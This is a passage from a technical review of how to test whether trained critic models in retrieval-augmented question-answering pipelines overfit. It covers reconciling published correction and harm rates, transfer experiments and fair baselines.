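| ASQA | OOD | 48.7% → 51.6% | 36.6% → 20.3% | 11.9% → 4.5% |
| PopQA | OOD | 66.1% → 69.2% | 35.8% → 17.8% | 15.5% → 4.7% |

On average across all five sets, training reduced false alarms from 12.9% to 4.6% and recall from 33.1% to 17.7%, so the trained critic misses more than four in five errors.

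The critic was about as cautious on new datasets as on HotpotQA. It flagged an average of 18.0% of incorrect drafts and 4.5% of correct drafts on the four out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 16.7% and 5.0% on HotpotQA. If it had only learned which HotpotQA drafts to leave alone, it should have raised more false alarms on the other datasets.

F1 (word overlap) rose less uniformly, by 1.8 points on HotpotQA, 5.8 on ASQA and less than 1 on each of the other three datasets. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 5.9 points but F1 by only 0.8.

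Xiao and colleagues argue that missed errors generally do less harm than false alarms. That depends on how accurate the drafts are. Per 100 HotpotQA questions, training reduced the number of wrong drafts flagged from about 15.5 to 8.6 and the number of right drafts flagged from 8.3 to 2.4. This removed 6.9 chances to correct an answer and 5.8 chances to spoil one. If only flagged drafts go to revision, the change improves final accuracy when revision is at least 1.2 times as likely to spoil a flagged right draft as to correct a flagged wrong one.

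The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.8 on TriviaQA, where most drafts are right, and 2.5 on Natural Questions. Caution is therefore easiest to justify on TriviaQA and hardest to justify on Natural Questions. But Natural Questions has the largest gain, so something besides caution must have contributed there, most likely better critiques.

Before training, the critic lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on HotpotQA and 3.2 on Natural Questions. After the first stage, which mainly taught caution, it raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.7 points. The second stage, which also rewarded the explanation and the proposed fix, increased those gains to 2.0 and 5.9. Teaching caution mostly stopped the critic from lowering accuracy, while most of the final gain came from training on the content of the critique.

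### Checking CRITIC-R1's tables

Xiao and colleagues also report that the critic corrected 38.9% of wrong answers on HotpotQA, with a harmful edit rate of 1.8%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with a gain of 2.0 points.

The test set has 7,405 questions, so about 3,599 drafts were right and 3,806 were wrong. A gain of 2.0 points is about 148 extra right answers. Correcting 38.9% of the wrong drafts would add about 1,480, so refinement would have to spoil about 1,332 right drafts, or 37% of them, to leave a net gain of 148. But harm of 1.8% means only about 65 spoiled answers if the denominator is right drafts, or 133 if it is all questions. With that little harm, refinement would need to correct only 213 to 281 drafts, or 5.6% to 7.4% of the wrong ones, to gain 148. The published figures therefore cannot share one denominator, or even describe the same set of drafts, if "correct" and "harm"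 have their ordinary meanings.

The other datasets allow the same check. The fourth column below is the spoiling rate that would reconcile the published correction rate with the published gain:

| Test set | Gain (points) | Published correction rate | Implied spoiling rate | False alarms | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.0 | 38.9% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Natural Questions | 5.9 | 22.3% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 17.6% |
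| TriviaQA | 1.3 | 26.9% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| ASQA | 2.9 | 20.9% | 16.1% | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| PopQA | 3.1 | 18.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 17.8% |

If the pipeline revises only drafts judged "incorrect", the correction rate cannot exceed the share of errors flagged, but it does on all five sets. The spoiling rate likewise cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, but the implied spoiling rate does on four sets. On PopQA the two rates are equal, which would mean that every false alarm turned a right answer into a wrong one.

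One possible explanation is that "unsure" verdicts also start revisions. Xiao and colleagues never state whether this happens, but they group "unsure" with "incorrect" when they describe over-aggressive judgements, which suggests that it does.

This would explain only some of the mismatch. Xiao and colleagues report that 51.7% of triggered revisions on HotpotQA corrected a wrong answer. Combined with the 38.9% figure, this implies that the pipeline revised 38.7% of all drafts. Only about 11% of drafts received "incorrect" verdicts, so "unsure" verdicts would have to account for the other 28%. Even then, the pipeline would have corrected 20.0% of all drafts and spoiled 18.0%, so almost every revision would have turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. TriviaQA has the same problem. On the other three sets, "unsure" verdicts could account for the mismatch.

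A change of scorer or sample is more likely. The main results use a language model as the judge, and the tables on critic behaviour may use a stricter rule, a subset of questions or freshly generated drafts. The PopQA figures support this suspicion. Precision, the share of "incorrect" verdicts that are justified, depends on draft accuracy:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-a)\,R}{(1-a)\,R + a\,F}$$

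where $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The published precision of 76.2% implies that about 54% of the PopQA drafts were right, but the main results put that figure at 66.1%.

These problems don't affect the accuracy gains, which depend only on accuracy with and without the critic. The correction rates are harder to use. If they are taken at face value, most of the gap between the training dataset and the others, which looks like overfitting, existed before training. The trained critic's rates were 38.9% on HotpotQA, its training dataset, and an average of 22.1% elsewhere. The untrained critic's were 33.9% and 20.6%, so training widened the gap by only about 3 points. TriviaQA, which the critic never trained on, had a slightly larger increase than HotpotQA.

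### What to report

For each dataset, a study should give four counts: drafts that stayed right, went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, or stayed wrong. Anyone can compute the gain and both rates from them, and nobody has to guess the denominators. The study should also state:

- which verdicts start a revision, and whether all other drafts stay as they were;
- whether the same scorer judged the same drafts in every table;
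- whether the reference answer helped to decide which drafts to revise.

The reference answer matters because a system that revises only drafts known to be wrong cannot spoil correct ones. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports results with and without a perfect check for wrong drafts. With the perfect check, its method corrected 46.55% of wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. With a realistic check, it corrected 38.63% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.48% of correct ones. A competing method corrected about 9% and spoiled 13.95%. By the break-even formula, the new method would help until draft accuracy reached about 90%, and the competing method only until about 39%.

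The counts also show why revision produced little or no gain. Zhang checked two sets of GSM8K records in detail. OLMo-3-7B got 533 answers right both before and after revision because its verifier never changed an answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, after correcting 27 and spoiling 31. Better decisions about when to revise might help the Phi model, but they could not help OLMo until it proposed some changes.

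### Changes in both directions in other systems

Several other studies from 2026 count improvements and harm, but they do not all count the same thing. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a scoring guide for each answer, and a second to score the answer, suggest an edit and rewrite it. The rewrite improved 73.17% of answers, left 20.11% unchanged and made 6.72% worse. GPT-5 judged this by scoring each answer from 0 to 5 on one criterion, such as clarity or numerical correctness. A wrong answer can become clearer and stay wrong, so the 73.17% is not a correction rate and cannot be used in the identity. The test examples also came from the same collection as the training examples, and the paper's out-of-domain test covered the model's scoring but not its rewrites.

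The result also depends on whether individual attempts or final answers are counted. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models make eight attempts at each mathematics problem, critique and revise every attempt over four rounds, and take the most common answer. For some models and rounds, revision spoiled more individual attempts than it corrected, although the final voted answers improved overall. For example, three of eight attempts at one problem might be right while the other five agree on a wrong answer, and all eight attempts at another problem might be right. If revision leaves five right attempts on each problem, the total falls from 11 to 10, but the vote is now right on both problems instead of one. Bilal and colleagues report corrected and spoiled votes as shares of all problems, so subtracting the spoiled share from the corrected share gives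 the change in accuracy.

Only two of these studies compare how a trained component changes answers to in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) questions. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer from memory and another to revise the first model's answers using three retrieved passages. They trained both on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The OOD test was WebQuestions, a set of web queries, most of which concern a single named entity.

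The reviser corrected more answers than it spoiled on every dataset except SciQ, one of its training datasets. On TriviaQA, 87% of its changes were successful corrections. The size of the gain also depends on how many answers the reviser changed. If the other 13% of changes all spoiled correct answers, the gain would be 0.74 points if the reviser changed 1% of answers and 7.4 points if it changed 10%.

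Comparing accuracy with and without the reviser fills this gap. FAITH uses two measures. Precision here means the share of right answers among questions that the model seems to know, because it got them right at least once in six tries. Truthfulness covers all questions and also credits refusals when the model doesn't know the answer. Changes are in points, and the ID column averages the three datasets:

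| Model and measure | ID change | OOD change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, precision | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, truthfulness | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, precision | −0.2 | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B, truthfulness | +0.2 | +1.8 |

The OOD change is larger in three of the four rows, so there is no consistent sign of overfitting. But most of the changes are tiny. On the 1,348 WebQuestions items, 0.3 points is about four questions. Precision also leaves out the questions the model can't answer on its own, where retrieved passages should help most.

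Kashani Motlagh and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model to decide from the question, draft and passages whether to revise at all, using examples from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It allowed 94% to 96% of the revisions that would correct an answer and 38% to 46% of those that would spoil one. Accuracy was 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than with always revising. In a single training run with DPR, the model recovered 40.1% of the accuracy lost to spoiled answers on PopQA, which it had not trained on, but only 14.6% on Natural Questions, which supplied the largest share of its training data.

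## Tests for overfitting

No single experiment can establish that a critic has overfitted, because each leaves some other explanation open. Each test below changes one thing and should give different results depending on whether the critic has overfitted or the improvement is robust.

| Test | Overfitting predicts | Robust improvement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the trained critic with a frozen one | Training raises ID accuracy, but OOD accuracy stays flat or falls | Training raises both |
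| Spend the same examples on training the generator | Either use helps on the training dataset, and neither helps elsewhere | Critic training also helps elsewhere |
| Pair the critic with an unfamiliar generator or retriever | The gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Train for longer or on more data | OOD accuracy peaks and then falls while ID accuracy keeps rising | Both level off together |
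| Reword the questions | The critic's verdicts change | The verdicts stay the same |
| Leave one dataset out of training | The gain on that dataset collapses | Most of the gain remains |
| Fix prompts and thresholds before testing | The gain is much smaller than with settings tuned to each dataset | The gain is about the same |

### Frozen and trained critics

A frozen critic shows how much of the gain comes from the base model's general ability. Wei and colleagues made this comparison for AlignRAG with three generators. They also tested a critic with ordinary training, which learned from critiques of the weak model's drafts but had no stronger answer to contrast them with. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on the five training datasets (ID) and on HotpotQA and SQuAD (OOD):

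| Critic | Qwen2.5 7B, ID | Qwen2.5 7B, OOD | Qwen2.5 14B, ID | Qwen2.5 14B, OOD | Llama 3.1 8B, ID | Llama 3.1 8B, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 13.8 | 59.2 | 18.0 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| Frozen | 59.4 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 20.5 | 57.8 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary training | 60.0 | 23.4 | 61.5 | 26.0 | 58.3 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive training | 62.1 | 29.9 | 62.8 | 30.7 | 60.6 | 27.5 |

Training did not lower OOD accuracy with any generator. With the 7-billion-parameter model, contrastive training raised ID accuracy by 2.7 points and OOD accuracy by 12.9 points over the frozen critic. The gain difference for the whole pipeline is about −11 points, whereas overfitting would make it positive. Ordinary training slightly lowered accuracy with all three generators on PopQA, even though PopQA was one of the training datasets.

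CRITIC-R1 has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Training the critic raised accuracy by 3.8 points on HotpotQA, its training dataset, and by 9.1 points on Natural Questions.

*RefCritic* (2025) reports more mixed results. It trained critics on mathematics and tested them on programming and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With one 14-billion-parameter model, the frozen critic scored 19.5% on GPQA. The score fell to 19.2% after supervised training and 18.9% after a first stage of reinforcement learning, then rose to 20.0% after a second. The programming score rose at every stage, from 20.9% to 22.9% overall. The GPQA changes are too small to show that training hurt performance there, and they give little evidence that it helped.

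### Room to improve

AlignRAG's larger OOD gain could simply reflect the larger number of wrong answers available to fix. Dividing the improvement by the frozen critic's error rate adjusts for this:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{frozen}}}{1 - A_{\text{frozen}}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter generator, training removed 6.6% of the in-distribution errors and 15.5% of the out-of-distribution errors. Room for improvement therefore explains only part of the difference between the two gains.

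In a mathematics experiment by Xi et al., a critic raised a strong reasoning model's accuracy from 84.6% to 86.6% on MATH-500, the in-distribution (ID) set, and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The OOD gain is more than four times as large almost entirely because the model made more errors on TheoremQA to begin with. The critic removed 13% of the ID errors and 11% of the OOD errors. A critic trained only by imitation judged TheoremQA answers correctly just 24.4% of the time but still raised accuracy by 8.1 points, so most of the improvement on TheoremQA evidently did not depend on correct verdicts.

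The calculation assumes that errors on both sets are equally fixable, which an unusually strong critic can help to check. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to catch misquoted or omitted table values. When the critic objects, the generator rewrites that part of its answer. They also ran the procedure with a much stronger critic that had the reference answer, which gives an approximate ceiling. The gains with one 8-billion-parameter generator were:

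| Test set | Trained critic (points) | Strong critic with the answer (points) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ, the training dataset | 1.11 | 1.80 | 62% |
| TableBench | 1.02 | 1.83 | 56% |
| FinQA | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% |

The critic achieved about the same share of the possible gain on all three sets, even though its raw gain fell by three quarters between WTQ and FinQA, which looks like overfitting. These shares are rough, because the FinQA figures are based on a handful of questions and the trained critic beat the supposed ceiling there when paired with another generator. This comparison with a ceiling would still suit AlignRAG and CRITIC-R1, whose published results don't include one.

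### A critic that supplies the answer

A critic can also raise accuracy by answering the question for the generator. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warns that, on tasks solvable in one step, a critic's best strategy may be to solve the task and tell the generator to copy the solution. AlignRAG's critic could easily do this, because its training template ends each critique with a rewritten answer.

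The ablations in AlignRAG make this explanation more plausible. These are the averages for the 7-billion-parameter generator with every kind of critic that Wei and colleagues tried:

| Critic | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, frozen | 59.4% | 17.0% |
| 72B, frozen | 61.6% | 21.5% |
| 8B, trained to prefer better critiques | 59.9% | 21.5% |
| 8B, trained on the 72B model's critiques | 60.4% | 21.6% |
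| 8B, ordinary training | 60.0% | 23.4% |
| 8B, contrastive training | 62.1% | 29.9% |

The contrastive critic is the only one whose training text, as described, includes a rewritten answer. It leads the others by at least 6.5 points on out-of-distribution data, but on in-distribution data it is only half a point ahead of a frozen critic with nine times as many parameters. If it were simply a better judge of evidence, it should have a clear lead on both. But the contrastive training may also have improved its criticism, so the pattern is only suggestive.

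Results for InstructRAG, a different system, support the same conclusion. InstructRAG trains the generator to write rationales from the passages, and AlignRAG uses InstructRAG's prompt for its strong rationales. Without a critic, InstructRAG reached 28.0% OOD accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter generator, compared with 13.8% for the untrained version. Most of the OOD improvement was therefore available without critique. When Wei and colleagues added their critic to InstructRAG, the OOD gains were 2.1, 8.5 and 1.0 points across the three generators, and the ID gains were 2.0, 0.8 and 1.3 points.

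The three generators' scores also converged. Their HotpotQA accuracies ranged from 17.1% to 23.3% without a critic and from 32.2% to 34.8% with the contrastive critic. The scores would converge if all three generators copied from the same source, but they could also converge if the critic fixed a fault the generators shared.

The missing control is to score the critic's rewritten answer without sending it to the generator. A second test would delete the rewritten answer and let the generator revise its draft using only the criticism. Suppose the critic's own answers scored about 30% out of distribution, and the criticism alone brought the pipeline to only 20%. The improvement would be real and would transfer, but it would come from a second question-answering model, and a developer could get it with less computation by using that model as the generator.

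### The same examples for the generator

Training a critic gives the pipeline extra data as well as an extra model. To separate the two, Xiao and colleagues used the same annotated examples to continue training the generator and compared the results:

| System | HotpotQA accuracy (ID) | Natural Questions accuracy (OOD for the critic) |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| Generator after further training | 50.5% | 51.7% |
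| Original generator with trained critic | 50.6% | 57.5% |

On HotpotQA, using the data to train the generator further worked as well as using it to train a critic. On Natural Questions, the critic added 5.9 points, while further generator training had almost no effect. Only the further generator training showed the pattern expected from overfitting.

The control, a further-trained generator, is less reliable than it appears in the table. Xiao and colleagues ran it twice, and its F1 score was 41.4 and then 48.8 on HotpotQA, and 52.8 and then 46.4 on Natural Questions. Random sampling of answers could hardly move an average over 7,405 HotpotQA questions by more than two points, so some setting probably changed between runs. Accuracy differed less, by 1.8 points on HotpotQA and 0.5 on Natural Questions. The critic's accuracy lead on Natural Questions is larger than either of these differences,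 but its F1 score of 52.2 falls between the control's two scores.

The generator and the critic were also matched only in the number of training examples. The generator had already trained on these questions and had little left to learn from them. The critic learned from a larger model's explanations of what was wrong with each draft, and the pipeline with the critic answers each question twice. A stricter control would train the generator on those explanations too, or use questions that neither model had seen.

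*Training Advisors* compares training the critic, the generator, or both on MuSiQue with the passages supplied. Success was 46.9% after training only the critic, 49.7% after training only the generator, and 63.6% after training both, so the two kinds of training taught largely different things, at least on the training task. Running the trained generator on other tasks would show whether its improvement transfers as well as the critic's.

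### Exchanging parts

A critic may fit the habits of the generator it trained with. The MuSiQue critic in *Training Advisors* learned by advising a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the researchers then paired it with three others. The untrained critic in this table is the same model before training:

| Generator | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Effect of training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
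| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% | 10.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% | 16.6 |

The effect of training fell by 30% to 71% with a new generator but stayed positive. Some of the drop may be because the larger models make different errors. On a web-search task, the smaller generator benefited most from advice about what to search for next, and the larger one from advice to stop searching and answer.

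Changing the source of evidence was riskier. The study trained one critic with supplied passages and another with Wikipedia search, then tested both on DeepDive, which requires web search. With the 27-billion-parameter generator, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered success from 48.8% to 44.5%, while the critic trained with search raised it to 49.8%. The 4.3-point drop is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, but the critic trained with search also did better with the 4-billion-parameter generator, reaching 34.4% success compared with 29.1% for the critic trained on supplied passages.

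Another result from the study shows why in-distribution accuracy can't detect this problem. In the main experiments, the critic trained on advice given at randomly chosen steps. A variant that trained only on advice given when the generator asked for help did about as well on the training task but transferred less consistently to other generators and tasks.

Exchanging individual jobs within a model can show which learned skill is responsible for a gain. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, had a search agent and its untrained version produce each answer together. They divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy when the trained agent performs the roles in $S$ and the untrained one performs the rest. The credit for role $i$ is its average contribution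 over every order in which the roles could pass to the trained agent:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of roles, and the credits add up to the total gain. For Search-R1 agents, the method credited query writing with at most about 16% of the gain. Learned stopping also added little, since a fixed number of searches came within a point of the trained agent. In one case, that number was one for Natural Questions and two for HotpotQA. Chandradevan and colleagues chose the best number using the test questions, which favours the fixed rule. The agents had trained on both datasets, so these results don't measure transfer.

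The same method would work on a critic. Suppose accuracy is 47% with an untrained critic, 49% with only the trained critic's verdicts, 48% with only its explanations and 52% with both. The verdicts add 2 points without the explanations (49 − 47) and 4 points with them (52 − 48), so their share of the 5-point gain is the average, 3 points. The explanations account for the other 2. If the verdicts still added 3 points on new datasets but the explanations added none, the critic would still detect errors well but would have overfitted in how it explains them.

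Some of the gain that transfers to new data may come from the format of the answer. In *CO-GRAFT*, the final-answer role accounted for 38% of one agent's gain on Natural Questions under exact matching but −5% under more lenient scoring. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) documents this effect on out-of-distribution multiple-choice tests. In four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain from reinforcement learning arose because the trained model put its answer in the box that the scoring program reads. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none of the gain came from this. Rescoring the same outputs with a second program that also reads answers elsewhere in the text separates formatting gains from gains in correctness, without new training.

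### Longer training

The most recognizable sign of overfitting is OOD accuracy that rises early in training and then falls. *WCM* (2026) reports this pattern for Flow-SDE, a method for training robot controllers. The critic in Flow-SDE estimates future reward and doesn't write comments, so the parallel with RAG is loose. Replacing the critic's estimates with zero improved OOD performance at a comparable ID level, which suggests that the critic contributed to the decline.

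Little comparable evidence exists for RAG critics. Wei and colleagues trained for two passes over their data and Xiao and colleagues for five, but neither group published OOD accuracy at regular intervals. Xiao and colleagues do report results after each of their two training stages. From the first stage to the second, accuracy rose on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, while F1 fell by 0.9 and 0.3 points respectively. Accuracy shows no sign of overfitting, but the reward also changed between the stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

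In *Reflective RAG*, Wu and colleagues found that supervised training alone lowered F1 on MuSiQue from 10.3 to 9.1, while exact matches stayed at 4.9%. Both measures rose on the other four datasets. Reinforcement learning then raised MuSiQue F1 to 14.1. When they rewarded the model's grades directly in a preliminary experiment, it began to grade too many passages as "useful", so the share of each grade is worth tracking along with accuracy.

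Developers can run this test by saving the critic at regular intervals during training and measuring the gain of each saved version. They need two OOD datasets, one to decide when to stop training and the other for the final test.

### Reworded questions and missing datasets

Rewording the question is the smallest shift a developer can make. The Mother Love Bone question could become "Which group did the singer front before Mother Love Bone, given that he died just before *Apple* came out?" The developer should keep the passages and the draft the same, because a reworded query could change what the retriever finds. The critic should then give the same verdict. Any model's output varies somewhat, so the developer should compare the share of verdicts that change with the share for a frozen critic.

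*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) describes a harder version of this test. Its critic ranks retrieved passages and is trained on questions altered in three ways, one of which adds a mistaken belief. The researchers retrained the critic without each type in turn, repeating other examples to keep the amount of training data constant. When they left out the mistaken-belief questions, the critic's score on such questions fell from 53.5% to 45.2%. The test questions didn't change, so this is a target drop of 8.3 points. The critic had evidently learned something specific to that kind of question.

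The same design would suit AlignRAG, which trained on five datasets. Wei and colleagues could train a new critic without 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding questions from the other four datasets to keep the total at 10,000. They could then compare it with the full critic on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both critics would get passages from the same retriever, which removes the main uncertainty in the published OOD comparison. Testing the new critic on HotpotQA would also show how much of the gain on that dataset came from training on other two-step questions. To run the same test on ASQA, they would have to leave out both ASQA and Natural Questions, because the two share questions.

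Leaving out a dataset requires less new data than the crossed design in which critics train on each dataset separately. However, the full critic may itself have overfitted to a feature common to all five datasets, such as short factual answers from Wikipedia, and this test would not detect that.

### Settings fixed in advance

Corrective RAG originally used different thresholds on different datasets. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) kept the original evaluator but used the PopQA thresholds on every dataset. It also replaced the generator with Phi-3-mini, a newer and smaller model, and replaced Google search with Wikipedia.

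| | PopQA (ID for the evaluator) | ARC-Challenge (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | 51.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with Corrective RAG | 54.4% | 85.2% |
| Questions rated "ambiguous" | 27.4% | 88.3% |

The gain fell from 3.0 points on PopQA to 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge, which is about five questions in a single run. Yan and colleagues reported a gain of 15.4 points on ARC-Challenge with thresholds chosen for that dataset. Fixed thresholds are one possible reason for the difference. Another is that Phi-3-mini already answers most of these science questions correctly, probably from memory, so better passages could not help much.

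The evaluator's ratings are more informative because they don't depend on the generator. On science questions, the evaluator almost always chose the middle category, so it rarely separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Some of those ratings may be right, since a Wikipedia passage can be partly useful for a science question. A developer could test whether the evaluator itself or only its thresholds failed to transfer by labeling some passages by hand and checking whether the relevant ones score higher.

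Yalavarthi also examined which words influenced the score in nine examples. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered the score of an article about mitochondria. For a question about who directed *Titanic*, a passage with the correct answer scored poorly, partly because of the film's title. Nine examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the entity-matching shortcut that the training labels allowed.

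He attributes the failure on science to training "exclusively on biographical entity questions", but PopQA is broader. His breakdown of its test questions includes 274 about countries, 196 about sports and 90 about directors. The evaluator also rated most questions about authors, composers, directors and genres as ambiguous. It therefore already had trouble with some kinds of question within its training dataset, which an in-distribution average would not show.

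### Critics that lost accuracy

Yang and colleagues' work on tables provides the clearest case of overfitting among these studies. They trained one version of their critic on errors the 8-billion-parameter generator had made, and another on errors they inserted into its answers by rule. The version trained on real errors improved on every combination of dataset and generator, and its average F1 for detecting errors rose from 69.5% to 78.2%. The version trained on inserted errors improved more on familiar data, but it did worse than the untrained critic on financial tables and on answers from an unfamiliar type of model. AlignRAG's critic also learned from somewhat artificial errors, since a far weaker model wrote its training drafts, but it showed no such loss on the two out-of-distribution datasets tested.

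*VERITAS* (2025) compares two ways of training a critic that rates image-and-text examples, measuring how well each critic's ratings correlate with people's. For a critic trained by supervised imitation, the correlation fell from 0.69 on familiar data to 0.31 on CLEVR, an unfamiliar dataset, while for one trained with GRPO it fell only from 0.72 to 0.63. Both critics rated the same data, so the difficulty of CLEVR cannot explain why the first critic's correlation fell about four times as far.

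The largest loss is in *Training Advisors*, which also tested Agent-RRM, another group's critic, trained on a teacher model's critiques and scores. On simulated airline customer service, Agent-RRM lowered the 27-billion-parameter generator's success rate from 74.4% to 49.4%. An untrained critic based on Kimi K3 lowered it to 62.5%, so a critic can give poor advice on this task without being overfitted. Agent-RRM slightly raised the 4-billion-parameter generator's success rate on the same task, from 31.3% to 33.8%, so a developer who tested only the smaller model would have missed the problem.

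## Choosing fair baselines

Weakening the baseline increases the measured gain, just as improving the critic does. Several early self-correction studies unintentionally used weakened baselines. The same mistakes can make an overfitted critic seem to work well outside its training data.

### Three faults in early studies

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran several published methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, mostly on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time. The scores are now out of date, but the faults they found in the experiments still occur.

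Some studies checked each answer against the correct one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong, so revision could never spoil a right answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, this raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds. When the model had to decide whether to revise without the correct answer, one round lowered its score to 38.1%. Random guessing with the same stopping rule would come close to 89.7%. Trying two of the four remaining options for each wrong answer would correct half the errors on average, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

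Other studies gave the baseline fewer model calls than the method they were testing. In one debate method, three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. The original study compared the debate with a vote among three answers, although two rounds of revision bring the debate's total to nine. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The debate scored 83.0% and the three-answer vote 82.5%, but a vote among nine answers scored 88.2%.

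The last fault was a weak first prompt. One of the original *Self-Refine* tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step identified any that were missing. In Huang and colleagues' rerun with that prompt, correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first draft covered 81.8%, and the same correction procedure lowered this to 75.1%.

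### How the faults distort a transfer test

Each fault can inflate the gain on one dataset more than on another. These invented gains, in points, show how overfitting could go unnoticed:

| Fault | Reported ID gain | Reported OOD gain | Fair ID gain | Fair OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers decide when to stop | 12 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Baseline gets only one draft | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| First prompt is weak on the new dataset | 8 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

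In the first row, the critic corrects 30% of wrong drafts on both datasets. It spoils 5% of right drafts on the training dataset and 25% on the new one, where half the drafts are right. These spoiled drafts are the only sign of overfitting, and using the correct answers removes them from the count.

The second row assumes that a vote using the same amount of computation adds 2 points on the training dataset and 5 on the new one. Sampling more answers requires no critique, so this part of the gain can carry over to new data even if the critic has learned nothing useful.

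In the last row, the developer wrote the drafting prompt for the training dataset and reused it on the new one, where it omits something about the expected answer. Drafts on the new dataset therefore score 25%, when a complete prompt would give 35%. Refinement brings either set of drafts to 36%. Conversely, if the prompt is weak only on the training dataset, the ID gain will be too large and a sound critic will look overfitted.

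### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues argue that many disagreements about self-correction come from mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its own best answer without outside help, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than other methods would produce.

For the first two questions, the draft must be the "best-possible initial response", so the generator may use any tools, documents or fine-tuning that the correction step can use. A system that searches the web only while correcting fails this condition, because it could have searched before drafting. The third question requires strong competing methods but not a strong draft. For every question, Kamoi and colleagues rule out experiments that use information unavailable in real use, such as the correct answer.

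They also consider a separate critic model unsuitable for answering the first two questions, since the improvement might come from the second model's knowledge. AlignRAG and CRITIC-R1 both use separate critics, so on this view they have to beat strong alternatives as well as their own drafts. A transfer test doesn't need such a strict standard, because comparing the same pipeline with and without its critic still shows whether the gain survives on new data. The stronger baselines help to show whether critique caused the gain.

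A recent study of financial questions shows how much access to the correct answers can matter. In *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG*, Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara (2026) describe a pipeline in which a judge scores each answer and can order up to two retries with more passages and more careful instructions. They report that accuracy rose from 53% to 86% on 150 questions about company filings, in a test where the judge had the reference answers. Without those answers, the full system scored 31%, which they call an acceptance rate in the text and accuracy in a table.

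The paper's counts cannot account for the 33-point rise in accuracy. That rise equals about 50 questions, but the judge without reference answers triggered retries on only 33, and 12 of those led to a correction, a gain of 8 points. Even if all 33 retries had succeeded, accuracy would have reached only 75%. The same judge accepted the other 117 answers at the first attempt, or 78% of all answers, which is hard to reconcile with an acceptance rate of 31%. The paper is also unclear about whether the reference answers guided the retries or only the scoring.

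Xiong and colleagues report that 36.4% of the initially wrong answers were corrected, but they divide the 12 corrections by the 33 answers that the judge flagged. At 53% accuracy, about 70 answers were wrong, so the correction rate is closer to 17%. In a printed example, the judge criticizes an answer about Apple's 2023 revenue for lacking a comparison with 2022, but not for giving the wrong figure. The $394.3 billion in the answer was Apple's revenue for fiscal 2022. The 86% is therefore poor evidence that self-correction works on financial documents.

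### Matching the amount of computation

A refinement loop runs the generator twice and the critic once. Since the cost of a pass is roughly proportional to the model's size and the amount of text, the number of ordinary drafts that the same computation would buy is about

$$k \approx 2 + \frac{N_{\text{critic}}}{N_{\text{gen}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and all passes are assumed to have the same length. AlignRAG costs about 3.1 drafts with the 7-billion-parameter generator and 2.6 with the 14-billion-parameter one. CRITIC-R1 costs at most 2.4, and less if most drafts skip revision. The true figures are somewhat higher when every draft is revised, because the later prompts also contain the draft and the critique. A developer should count the tokens that each system actually processes.

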